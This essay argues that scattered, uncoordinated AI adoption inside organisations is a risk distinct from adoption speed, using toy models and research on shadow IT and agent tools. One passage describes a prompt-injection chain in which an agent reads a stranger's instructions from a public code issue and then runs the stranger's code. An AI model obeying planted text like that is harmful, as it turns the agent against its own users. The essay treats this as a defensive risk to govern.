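# Fragmented AI adoption as a risk separate from the speed of deployment

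## What fragmented adoption means and how it differs from fast adoption

AI adoption is fragmented when it happens through many separate decisions by staff, teams and vendors, and no single body has a full view of it or is responsible for it. Deployment speed is how much AI an organisation or a society puts into use per unit of time. The claim that scattered decisions can produce unsafe deployments even at a moderate pace makes sense only if fragmentation and speed can vary independently. People easily confuse the two because an organisation in a hurry often lets its departments choose for themselves.

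A firm that adopts 24 AI tools in a year could send every request through a single office, which checks what data the tool will handle, names an owner and adds the tool to a list. Or twelve departments could each pick two tools and tell nobody. The speed is the same either way, and the staff may even end up with the same products. But if a vendor announces a data breach, the office can look up which teams use that vendor, while a firm without such an office has to call all twelve departments and hope that somebody in each one remembers.

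Adoptions per year is a rough measure of speed, because a trial with five users and an assistant on every laptop each count as one adoption. A careful count would weight each tool by its use. Fragmentation needs other measures: the number of people or units that decide independently, the number of vendors, and the share of use outside the view of the best-informed decision-maker. The single office makes every decision and sees every tool. Among the twelve departments, the best-informed sees only two of the 24 tools, so eleven-twelfths of the firm's AI is outside its view. If that firm adopted only four tools a year, each chosen by a different department, its speed would fall by five-sixths, but three-quarters of its tools would still be outside any one department's view.

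These measures can give different results for the same firm. If twelve departments choose their AI tools separately but enter every tool in a shared register, the firm has twelve decision-makers and no hidden use. Whether it is fragmented depends on whether anyone reads the register and has the authority to act on it. The twelve departments might also choose the same vendor without consulting each other, in which case the firm would have a uniform product despite its scattered decisions. The share of AI use that is hidden is probably the most informative measure, but it is the hardest to obtain because nobody is in a position to count it.

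That difficulty also makes the speed of adoption harder to measure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study, reports that 41 US federal agencies documented more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Brookings attributes some of the growth to clearer reporting guidance. It also notes that some offices are unsure what to report and that the count excludes AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency. An organisation with scattered adoption will tend to understate how fast it is adopting AI, and when it improves its records, the newly recorded uses will look like a surge in adoption.

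Real organisations fall in different places on the two scales. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Official adoption was cautious, and some interviewees described planning or regulatory cycles of four or five years. Yet interviewees at all but one operator said staff were using AI tools without approval. Fortune (2026) describes companies where dozens of teams and individuals start their own AI projects. The chief AI officer of the consultancy West Monroe told the magazine that executives know of three things that matter to their business, but that if you ask around, everyone has 300 uses for AI.

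| | Coordinated | Fragmented |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The imagined firm with one office: 24 tools in a year, all on one list | Companies in Fortune's account, where dozens of teams start their own AI projects |
| Slow | The one Australian operator that blocked unapproved tools early and reported no hidden use | The other 26 operators, where official adoption is cautious and staff use public tools anyway |

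Neither fragmented example fits its category perfectly. Many of the projects in the Fortune account never finish, so counting those started overstates how much AI is in use. The Australian operators count as slow adopters because their staff's hidden use of AI was shallow. Interviewees described drafting, summarising and some coding help, and none knew of unapproved AI that acted by itself or ran inside operational systems. A sceptic could still say, with some justification, that if most of the staff already use a chatbot, adoption has been quick and the organisation has failed to notice. Separating growth from control is an old idea. *Expansion and Control of End-User Computing* (Munro, Huff and Moore, 1987) built a single framework around both when the office microcomputer was the new technology.

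The pace at which AI capabilities improve is a third quantity that should be kept separate from these two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats improving capabilities and deeper adoption as separate drivers that jointly change how risks arise. A firm could freeze all purchases for a year, making its deployment speed zero, and still see its existing assistant become much more capable because the vendor has replaced the underlying model. Deployment can also be fast without any improvement in capabilities, as when an organisation spreads an ageing model to thousands of new users. Fast progress does make planning harder, and Brookings warns that a pilot programme launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. But this difficulty comes from the technology and affects a firm equally whether it has one office or twelve separate deciders choosing its AI tools.

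### How AI enters piecemeal

The most familiar route is the public tool. An employee opens a chatbot in a browser or on a phone and pastes in a document to get a summary, without a purchase order or a manager's agreement. This is the core of what people mean by shadow AI, which is AI used at work outside the organisation's approval and oversight. The motive is usually practical. *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a Capgemini executive who describes a software developer using a phone to visit an unapproved website because the employer has supplied no tool for answering a question. Survey and incident data are needed to establish how common this is and what harm has followed.

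Local approval differs because someone with authority has agreed to the tool. A head of marketing might pay for a copywriting tool from the marketing budget, or a team of engineers might agree on a coding assistant. Research on older technology calls open arrangements like these "business-managed IT". *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 publications and separated covert "shadow IT" from business-managed IT, which a business unit runs openly, with the IT department's knowledge or under a split of duties. Such arrangements don't necessarily fragment adoption, but they do when each department approves tools only for itself and nobody is responsible for the tools as a whole.

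Something close to this happened at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with about 1,000 employees. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people there and an internal survey with 260 responses. The company had spent years giving its teams more autonomy. It had general guidelines on AI, but teams read them differently, chose different tools and developed their own practices, and one software team wrote its own rules. "It is part of the TV 2 culture that anything goes", one interviewee said. The pace of adoption also differed, with 92% of respondents using AI in one editorial unit and 59% in another. Moe and colleagues call the result fragmented governance, though the harm their interviewees described was mostly that teams failed to learn from one another, and the study does not set out to measure safety.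 The case shows that adoption can fragment without anyone disobeying rules or hiding what they do. Fragmented adoption is therefore a wider category than shadow AI, and a company could eliminate every unapproved tool and still have it.

The remaining route is through vendors. A company approves a program for writing documents or handling customer records, and a later update adds an AI function that summarises, drafts or searches across files. Such a function, called an embedded AI feature, can arrive without anyone in the company deciding to adopt it. Interviewees in the Australian study said that vendors "were effectively turning [features] on", which left security teams with only a rough idea of what the software could now do. They also described staff using approved technology, on data they were authorised to see, in ways that nobody had assessed.

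Writers disagree somewhat about whether such features count as shadow AI. *Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Semionovas, 2026), a master's thesis from Kaunas University of Technology, includes AI-enabled features when staff use them without explicit approval. After interviews in six organisations, Semionovas added a step to his governance framework for reassessing approved software once it acquires AI functions. The step makes sense whether or not such features count as shadow AI, since an approval given before the function existed can hardly have covered it.

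### From end-user computing to AI agents

None of these routes is new in kind. In the 1970s and early 1980s, large companies had central data-processing departments that wrote the programs everyone else used. Then easier programming languages let accountants and market researchers write their own, a practice known as end-user computing. *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) describes a multi-billion-dollar manufacturer under the pseudonym "APEX". More than 3,000 people used the system on which staff ran their own programs, and its use was growing by almost 25% a year, compared with 10% for the company's total data-processing budget. One person had built an undocumented model that produced sales targets for each region. Those targets passed through other home-made programs and were eventually used to calculate salesmen's bonuses. APEX had documentation standards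 for critical systems, but users judged for themselves whether a system was critical, so the standards rarely applied.

Two details of APEX carry over well to AI. The first is that almost all the computers sat in one central department, which could see how much processing time each group used but had little idea what the programs were for. The same may be true of a company that buys one approved chatbot for everybody. The second is the users' motive. They complained most about the central programmers, and one described a wait of at least eight months before work on a request would begin. The account rests on about thirty interviews at one company, so it is evidence of how fragmented adoption happens, not how often, although Rockart and Flannery say their other six sites looked similar.

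The research firm INPUT (1981) described an "uncoordinated expansion" of systems that user departments had acquired, often without review by the data-processing staff or a steering committee. It also found that companies could not easily add up what they were spending on these systems. Personal computers then put the hardware on people's desks. Pyburn, in *Managing Personal Computer Use*, looked at eight firms and described a dilemma for their computing managers, in which too much control might send users "underground" and too little led to badly chosen applications.

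With cloud services, people no longer had to set up a machine or install software. Anyone with a web browser and a company card could subscribe to a file store or a project planner, and "shadow IT" became the standard term for hardware, software and services used at work without the IT department's approval. Many chatbots were free, so people could use them without a card. But they ran mostly in a browser, where a company that watches its web traffic can see them.

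With a chatbot, a person decides what to do with the text the model returns, but in an AI agent the model itself chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line or the file system. Commercial coding assistants fit this definition, and so does a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst writes in an afternoon.

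Such a script is hard to capture in the inventory, the organisation's list of its AI systems and uses, with an owner for each. Companies often compile inventories from software that somebody has installed or paid for, but a script has no installer or invoice. Its network traffic may look like that of any other program that contacts a web service, and if the model runs on the laptop, there is no outside traffic to detect.

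Access grants are just as easy to miss. When you click "allow" on a service's request to read your calendar, you grant it access to your account elsewhere, usually through a standard called OAuth. The service receives a kind of key instead of your password, and that key may keep working long after you have forgotten the click. An agent given the key can read, and perhaps send or delete, whatever the grant covers. A list of approved products will not show which accounts those products can reach. The usual proposal for catching both the scripts and the grants is central intake, a single process that every proposed use must go through to be reviewed and recorded.

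Canale and Soulis put the difference that agents make into a small model. Let $X_t$ be the number of unapproved tools, scripts and automations in a company in month $t$, and $A_t$ the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees creates $\rho$ new items a month. The company retires a share $\delta$ of the stock each month, and a share $\phi$ of the stock consists of items that are themselves agents and create $\sigma$ further items each. Then

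$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)\,X_t + \rho A_t.$$

The stock levels off as long as $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$, but once $\sigma\phi$ is larger, the stock grows exponentially regardless of the number of employees. Canale and Soulis do not say that this has happened at any company; their parameter values are illustrative, and they know of no measurement of $\sigma$. The model still helps distinguish speed, which $\rho$ and $A_t$ concern, from visibility, which largely determines the retirement rate $\delta$ because a company can only retire what it has found, apart from items that people abandon.

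The wider argument about fragmentation seems to have no single founding text. Its explanation of why people bypass central control comes from four decades of research on end-user computing and shadow IT, and its account of how autonomous teams diverge comes from studies of organisations like TV 2. The idea that small failures might add up comes from work on large-scale risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) hypothesises that many interacting disruptions weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse. Perhaps the nearest antecedent is Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay on AI in the US government. It calls the choice between speeding up and slowing down adoption oversimplified, because no universal lever controls the rate across the federal government, and recommends judging each intervention by its own costs and benefits. It also holds that gradual adoption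 is significantly safer than a rapid scale-up.

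## The case that fragmentation is a danger of its own

To show that scattered decisions are dangerous in themselves, we have to hold speed constant. In both versions of the comparison, the imagined firm adopts 24 new AI tools a year, but in one a single office chooses them all and in the other twelve teams choose separately. If the firm is less safe with twelve teams choosing, the pace of adoption can't be the reason. The argument has four parts: more people can wrongly approve a tool, fewer people see how tools combine, each team has less reason to pay for protection, and nobody can clean up afterwards. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but they help us find out how large an effect could be and which assumptions it depends on.

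### Twelve chances to say yes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what happens when any one of several agents can take an action that affects them all. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides the benefits are worth it and cools the planet anyway. All twenty mean well, but the most optimistic country decides for the whole group, and the most optimistic member of a large group has usually overestimated the benefits.

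In their model an initiative has a true value $V^*$, and each agent sees $V^*$ plus a random error with cumulative distribution $F$. If $V^*$ is negative, one agent mistakes it for positive with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$. The probability that at least one of $N$ independent agents does so is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent goes wrong about 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents goes wrong about half the time.

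Suppose half of the tools offered to the firm would harm it and half would benefit it. Anyone who assesses a tool accepts a harmful one with probability 0.05 and a good one with probability 0.8. If one office assesses every tool, harmful ones make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6%, of what the firm adopts. If twelve teams each assess every tool independently and any of them can adopt it, the firm adopts a harmful tool with probability $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 0.46, and almost certainly adopts a good one. The harmful share rises to 31%. Among 24 adopted tools, an average of 7.6 would be harmful instead of 1.4, although each team is as careful as the office.

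Fragmentation would also tend to speed up adoption, but holding the total at 24 tools hides this effect. The office has to review about 56 candidates to find 24 it will accept, while the twelve teams need only about 33. Given the same 56 candidates, the teams would adopt 41 tools, 13 of them harmful. This overlap may be one reason people blame speed for problems caused by fragmentation as well.

The harm in this example arises because one team's approval is enough to let a tool in. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a silly rule, under which only the tallest member of the group may decide, would remove the bias towards action. A majority vote would do much better than the single office, as long as the teams' errors are independent. If a tool needed approval from seven of the twelve teams, a harmful one would get in less than once in a million tries, and the firm would still accept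 98% of the good ones.

Economists had studied much the same structure thirty years earlier. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compared a "polyarchy", where either of two units can accept a project, with a "hierarchy", where both must approve it. If each unit accepts a project with probability $p$, the polyarchy accepts it with probability $p(2-p)$ and the hierarchy with probability $p^2$. The polyarchy therefore accepts more bad projects but rejects fewer good ones.

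The single office makes that second error with a fifth of the good tools it sees. If both firms face the same candidates, the twelve teams do better than the office whenever the benefit of a good tool is more than about twice the damage from a harmful one. That is plausible for writing aids, but much less so for a tool that can reach the customer database. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be the more plausible. They added in 1985 that the case for hierarchy may be stronger where one unit's decision affects how well another unit's projects turn out.

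So far a harmful tool has counted the same whether one team uses it or all twelve do. If everything the office approves goes to all twelve teams, its 1.4 harmful tools produce about 17 cases of a team using a harmful tool. The scattered firm's 7.6 harmful tools each reach only about 1.3 teams, which makes about 10 cases. The scattered firm therefore suffers less if a bad tool hurts only the team that picked it. The unilateralist's curse applies to the firm only if one team's tool can hurt everybody, and the next two mechanisms are reasons to think that it can.

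### Combinations that no team sees

Two tools can each pass a safety check and still be dangerous together. Twenty-four tools make $24 \times 23 / 2 = 276$ pairs, and an office with a list of all the tools can examine any pair. If 12 teams have two tools each and see only their own, they can examine only 12 pairs in total. The other 264 pairs each combine tools from two different teams. Slower adoption would not make those pairs visible to the teams. If each team adopted only one tool a year, there would be just 66 pairs after the first year, but no team would see any of them.

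Suppose one tool can read customer files but can't send anything out of the company, and another can send data out but can't read files. Neither can leak the files. An AI agent with access to both can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a proof that checking components one at a time cannot rule this out. Write $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ for everything that a set of abilities $A$ makes possible, $u_1$ for reading files, $u_2$ for sending data and $f$ for the leak, which needs both. Then

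$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

The tools are each safe alone but unsafe together. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and reports a provisional patent on the paper's methods, but a reader can check this proof in a minute. Spera also acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more abilities at once. Such steps can be harmless, as when a travel planner needs both a fare and a visa check before it books a flight, so the figure shows how common they are but not how often they are dangerous.

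*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an AI agent, pass a check individually but are risky in combination. Of 1,520 skills taken from a public registry called ClawHub, 651 passed the individual check, forming 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22% of these pairs because their combined abilities matched one of ten forbidden patterns, such as reading files and sending data out. After examining a sample of 200 by hand, with help from two language models, the researchers concluded that about 18% of the flagged pairs were real risks, or roughly 4% of all pairs (with a range of 2.5% to 6%).

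If the firm's 24 tools behaved like those skills, about 11 of its 276 pairs would be risky, and the twelve teams together would see an average of half a risky pair. Eleven is probably an overestimate, because skills installed in the same agent share everything, while a marketing tool and a payroll tool interact only if an account, agent or person connects them.

A control experiment in the same study provides more direct evidence against the argument. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair, so having the pair did not make them more willing. For a firm worried about this kind of request, the choice of model may matter more than which tools are installed together.

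But in those trials the user asked for the harmful act outright. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks by outsiders. One example combines a skill that reads issues posted on a code-hosting site with a skill that installs and runs software. A stranger writes instructions into a public issue, and the agent reads them through the first skill and uses the second to run the stranger's code. Both skills had passed the registry's security review, and agents carried out chains like this in most of the trials. Here the combination does make the difference, because without the second skill the planted instructions would have no skill to trigger.

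An office that can see all 276 pairs may never review them, since there are too many to discuss one by one, but software could do much of the checking. The checker that Wang and colleagues built takes less than a millisecond per installation, though it covers only their ten patterns. It also needs a list of everything installed. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly notes that, for groups of agents, a monitor that reads every agent's context would simplify the problem, but that in practice the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms. The same situation can arise inside one company when twelve teams use twelve vendors.

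### Protection that pays only if others pay too

Even a team that knows its tool is risky may have a good reason to leave it unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) begin *Interdependent Security* with the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. The security an airline gets from its spending on screening therefore depends on whether other airlines screen their bags too.

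Two teams can take the place of the airlines in the model. Each can pay $c$ to protect itself, perhaps by limiting what its tool can access and monitoring it. A team that does not pay suffers a loss $L$ from its own tool with probability $p$. Trouble also spreads from an unprotected team to the other with probability $q$, causing the same loss even if the other team is protected. The model assumes that each team can suffer the loss only once, so two failures are no worse than one.

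Suppose the other team does not protect itself. Paying for protection then costs $c + qL$ in expectation. Going without costs $pL + (1-p)qL$, since the other team's trouble adds damage only if one's own tool has not already done it. Protection is the cheaper choice when

$$c + qL < pL + (1-p)qL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c < p(1-q)L.$$

If the other team does protect itself, the condition relaxes to $c < pL$, because protection is no longer wasted in cases where the other team's failure would have caused the loss anyway.

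Take $L$ = 1,000,000, $p = q$ = 0.2 and $c$ = 180,000. The two thresholds are then 160,000 and 200,000, and the price of protection lies between them. One team's expected costs are:

| | Other team is protected | Other team is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| This team pays for protection | 180,000 | 380,000 |
| This team does not | 200,000 | 360,000 |

Each team protects itself only if the other does. It is therefore stable for both to be protected or for neither to be, but each team expects to lose twice as much when neither is. Two teams that don't talk to each other can get stuck without protection even if neither makes a mistake.

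A single office that bears both teams' costs would protect both at any price up to 360,000 per team. Teams that decide separately are certain to buy protection only if it costs less than 160,000. Between 160,000 and 200,000, they need to coordinate, and one team's promise to pay is enough to persuade the other. Between 200,000 and 360,000, a promise is not enough, because each team would rather go unprotected whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both paid. Below 160,000 or above 360,000, the outcome is the same whoever decides.

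With more teams, the result depends on how trouble spreads. Kunreuther and Heal contrast a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, with a computer virus, which can infect every machine on a network. With a virus, a team facing $n-1$ unprotected others will pay for protection only if $c < p(1-q)^{n-1}L$. For twelve teams and the same numbers, that threshold is about 17,000, even though the protection would be worth 200,000 if everyone else had it. With a bomb, the threshold hardly changes, at about 163,000. A stolen password that opens the firm's shared files is like the virus, while a faulty spreadsheet that one team passes to another is more like the bomb.

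Unlike rival airlines, teams in one company have a common employer and may care about each other's losses, which could make them more willing to pay for security. But the loss from a breach often falls on the company as a whole, which gives the team with the tool even less reason to pay. Fixing this doesn't require one office to choose every tool. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that don't comply. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the model to agents who differ from one another and work out when a change by some of them leads the rest to change too. A company could remove much of the risk with one rule, that no tool accesses shared data without certain protections, provided somebody can tell which tools access it.

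### No owner for the whole

The three mechanisms so far concern how bad tools get in and how damage spreads. A firm's response then depends on whether anybody knows the tool is there. If a vendor is breached and the firm has to ask each department whether it uses the vendor's tool, nobody can patch or withdraw the tool until it is found. Even then, somebody needs the authority to switch it off. Each team may also assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

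Finding the cause afterwards is harder still. The team that suffers a leak may not be the one whose tool leaked the data. Kunreuther and Heal note that insurers generally pay for a client's loss no matter who caused it, partly because causes are hard to assign. In the Lockerbie case, forensic experts needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where it had come from, even though airlines keep records of luggage. A firm trying to trace a leak through a tool it had never heard of would have no logs, and might have no contract obliging the vendor to help.

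Slow discovery multiplies the harm from bad choices. If the office takes three months on average to notice and remove a harmful tool, and the scattered firm takes nine, the office's 1.4 harmful tools add up to about 4 months of exposure and the teams' 7.6 add up to about 68. The teams let in about five times as many harmful tools, but their total exposure is about sixteen times as long. These delays are guesses, but any extra time the scattered firm takes to discover harmful tools would widen the gap in the same way.

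The same reasoning answers an objection to the formula $1-(1-p)^N$. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify claims that advanced AI systems are safe, considers a model in which each of $n$ AI subsystems independently has a small chance of causing an unacceptable outcome. The report rejects that model, partly because developers can see failed attempts and react. In its deliberately extreme example, developers respond to one clear attempt at catastrophe by withdrawing all their systems until they have justified the systems' safety again.

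A firm can also learn from near misses, so harms should not simply accumulate as they do in the formula. But this helps a coordinated firm much more than a fragmented one, because a firm can learn only from what it sees. If an assistant sends a client's file to the wrong address, an office with a list of the firm's AI tools can check the other 23 for the same fault, while a team acting alone can check only one.

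### How much depends on the assumptions

The harmful share rises from 6% to 31% only if all twelve teams consider every tool. Real teams have different needs, and a legal department won't consider a video editor. If only one team considers each tool, the harmful share is 6%, the same as the office's. The table shows the cases in between. Its last column gives the highest rate at which an office that accepts 80% of good tools could accept harmful ones and still do no worse than the teams.

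| Teams that consider each tool | Harmful share of tools adopted | Harmful tools among 24 | Break-even error rate for a central office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.4 | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 2.2 | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 3.8 | 15% |
| 12 | 31% | 7.6 | 37% |

The bottom row is the closer fit for general-purpose chatbots and note-takers, which almost any team might want, and the top rows are closer for specialist software. The results also depend on the assumption that half of all tools are harmful. If only a tenth were, twelve teams would adopt 1.2 harmful tools out of 24 and the office would adopt 0.2, so the gap would be larger as a ratio but much smaller in absolute terms.

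The teams' errors are unlikely to be independent either, because the teams read the same reviews and see the same demonstrations, and any flaw a vendor hides is hidden from all of them. If all twelve always reached the same verdict, they would act as a single decider and the curse would disappear. If they always agreed on half of the tools and judged the other half independently, the harmful share would be 22%, or 5.3 tools. If they always agreed on nine tools in ten, it would be 10%, or 2.4 tools. So correlation shrinks the effect, but it has to be very strong to make the effect negligible. It also creates a separate danger of many teams failing together, which the argument about variety covers.

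Teams can do better still if they talk to each other. If marketing hears that finance tested a transcription tool and rejected it, marketing may think twice. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible agents need not even talk, because each agent's choice matters only if nobody else has acted, and in that case the others probably saw something wrong. In its example, fifteen scientists are each 75% accurate about whether a paper would be harmful to publish. In equilibrium, a scientist who thinks publication is a good idea goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, a harmful paper then has about a 43% chance of being published, whereas it would almost certainly be published if all the scientists followed their own judgement.

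That is a large improvement but still a poor result, and a majority vote does far better, according to the post. A team in a company would also struggle to reason this way, because in a scattered firm it would rarely realise that other teams had looked at the same tool and turned it down. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar adjustment and doubt that people could carry it out in practice. Shared information helps more with the other mechanisms. A common list, if someone reads it, exposes the 264 hidden pairs and gives the firm something to search after a breach. It does less to improve protection, because a team that learns its neighbours are unprotected has even less reason to pay for its own.

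A broader objection is that independent action does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who were right to defy the majority, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that society already restrains such people enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point, but reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse is real even if excessive deference used to offset it. Inside a company, the equivalent claim would be that staff are too timid about new tools and need encouragement. That may be true of some companies, but it would be an odd claim about organisations like the Australian operators, whose staff already use unapproved tools under cautious official policies.

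Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch the bad ones. Institutions often absorb individual errors in this way. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, where such checks don't exist yet. For a company, this means fragmented choice is fairly safe where a later check will catch a bad tool, such as a firewall that blocks uploads or an editor who reads every draft. It is least safe where the tool acts directly on live systems and nobody reviews the result.

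The most serious challenge is that the example assumed the central office judges tools as well as any team does. A team of accountants knows what its work requires, and a central office may not. The table shows how much worse the office's judgment can be before it loses its advantage. When all twelve teams consider each tool, the office can accept up to 37% of harmful tools, more than seven times a team's rate, or 23% if it also turns away half of the good ones. When only two teams consider each tool, the limit is 8%, so a slightly careless office would do worse than the teams it replaced. If only the quality of choices matters, the case for one office is strong for tools that everybody wants and weak for specialist ones. The office's ability to see combinations of tools and to recall a tool depends much less on how well it judges individual tools.

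There is also some reason to expect a central office to make bad decisions. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company whose division managers know their local conditions and slant their reports in their own favour. When coordination matters more, headquarters gives less weight to each division's circumstances, so managers exaggerate more and headquarters learns less. Managers who make their own decisions communicate better as the need to coordinate grows. If their interests are close enough to the company's, leaving decisions with them can be better even when coordination is extremely important. Central control works better when managers strongly favour their own divisions and the need for coordination is great.

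That model is about decisions such as how far to standardise a product across countries, so it applies to safety reviews only by analogy. Still, it suggests that the office's error rate may not be fixed. A marketing team that expects a refusal has a strong incentive to exaggerate the tool's benefits and play down the data it will use, so the more often the office refuses requests, the less it may be able to trust the forms.

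## The case that speed is the underlying cause

One objection is that holding speed constant assumes away the real problem. On this view, companies seldom choose to have twelve separate decision-makers. They end up with them because AI tools arrive faster than anyone can review them, so slower adoption would prevent most of the fragmentation. People often call this gap between adoption and control a governance lag.

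The imagined firm's single office has to review about 56 candidates a year to find 24 tools it will accept. One reviewer who spends four working days on each can just manage that in a working year of about 225 days. If the firm decides it wants 48 new tools a year, the office has to review 112 candidates, and the reviewer can get to only half of them. The other departments face a queue that never shortens, and some will adopt tools without the office's review, perhaps with a manager's approval. The firm's choices become scattered even though nobody decided they should be. If the firm went back to 24 tools a year, the reviewer could keep up, and departments would have less reason to avoid the office.

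AI agents could make the shortage of reviewers much worse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents can act faster than people can check them, and that tired reviewers start approving requests by reflex. One control it suggests is a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. But slowing the agents would not fix a separate risk the report lists, that several agents each hold part of the record of what happened and no single log shows the whole.

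### Evidence that adoption outruns control

In a survey of about 200 senior legal executives, nearly 60% believed that AI adoption was moving faster than governance in their organisations (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces governance, legal leaders warn*). The figure was 77% in an IBM survey of technology executives, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds a similar lag in governments' capacity to govern AI.

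The best evidence about motive comes from the accounting firm EY (2026), which surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping pace with deployment. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers know that their organisation has bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster. This fits the speed view well, because these organisations had governance processes but were in too much of a hurry to follow them.

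The other survey answers are harder to interpret. "Adoption is outpacing governance" could be true because adoption is fast or because governance is missing. In the legal survey, 41% of respondents did not yet have a basic governance framework, including 14% with no formal approach. An organisation without a review process will leave its tools unreviewed however slowly it adopts them.

Controls also seem to be disappearing. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a proposal for enforcing AI policies automatically, cites a report on data breaches that measured six governance controls in both 2025 and 2026. Five of the six had become less common, and 68% of the breached organisations had no AI governance policy. If governance were merely slow, we would expect controls to spread too slowly, not become rarer. Haste could explain the decline if busy companies drop their checks, but so could neglect.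 Breached organisations are also not a typical sample.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. In a survey by the software company OneTrust, reported by EconoTimes, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. If reviews slow adoption, the companies with the weakest oversight will tend to adopt fastest. Fast adoption and poor control would then occur together even if speed caused none of the harm. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) classes the speed gap, overloaded staff and shadow AI as separate failures, which is sensible for record-keeping but doesn't show how often one leads to another.

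It is also unclear what "slower" would mean in practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. The pace is also already uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years before widespread use.

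These bottlenecks slow an organisation much more than they slow an employee with a browser, which is how the cautious Australian operators ended up with staff using unapproved tools. A defender of the speed view can reply that the speed of staff demand is what matters, and that staff there wanted AI quickly. That may be right, but it weakens the case for slowing official adoption as a remedy, because doing so doesn't reduce staff demand.

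### How speed and visibility combine

Canale and Soulis, whose equation for AI agents appeared earlier, start from a simpler model of ordinary shadow IT. Let $S_t$ be the number of unapproved tools in month $t$ and $A_t$ the number of people who adopt such tools. Each of them adds $\kappa$ tools a month, and the company loses a share $\delta$ of the stock, as before:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,S_t + \kappa A_t.$$

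Once all $N$ employees are adopters, $\kappa N$ tools arrive each month. The stock stops growing when the same number leave, that is, when $\delta S = \kappa N$, so it settles at

$$S^* = \frac{\kappa N}{\delta}.$$

If each employee at a 1,000-person company adds one unapproved tool every 20 months ($\kappa$ = 0.05), and the company loses 5% of its unapproved tools each month, the total levels off at 1,000, or one per employee.

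Here too, speed and visibility have separate parameters, $\kappa$ and $\delta$, so we can change one without the other. Halving the creation rate alone halves the stock. But if the retirement rate also falls to a quarter of its former level, the stock instead doubles to 2,000 tools. This could happen if a company cut its software budget and closed the office that tracked its tools. The stock would grow gradually, to about 1,140 tools after one year and 1,260 after two. Managers might well miss the increase because they would see new tools arriving at half the old rate.

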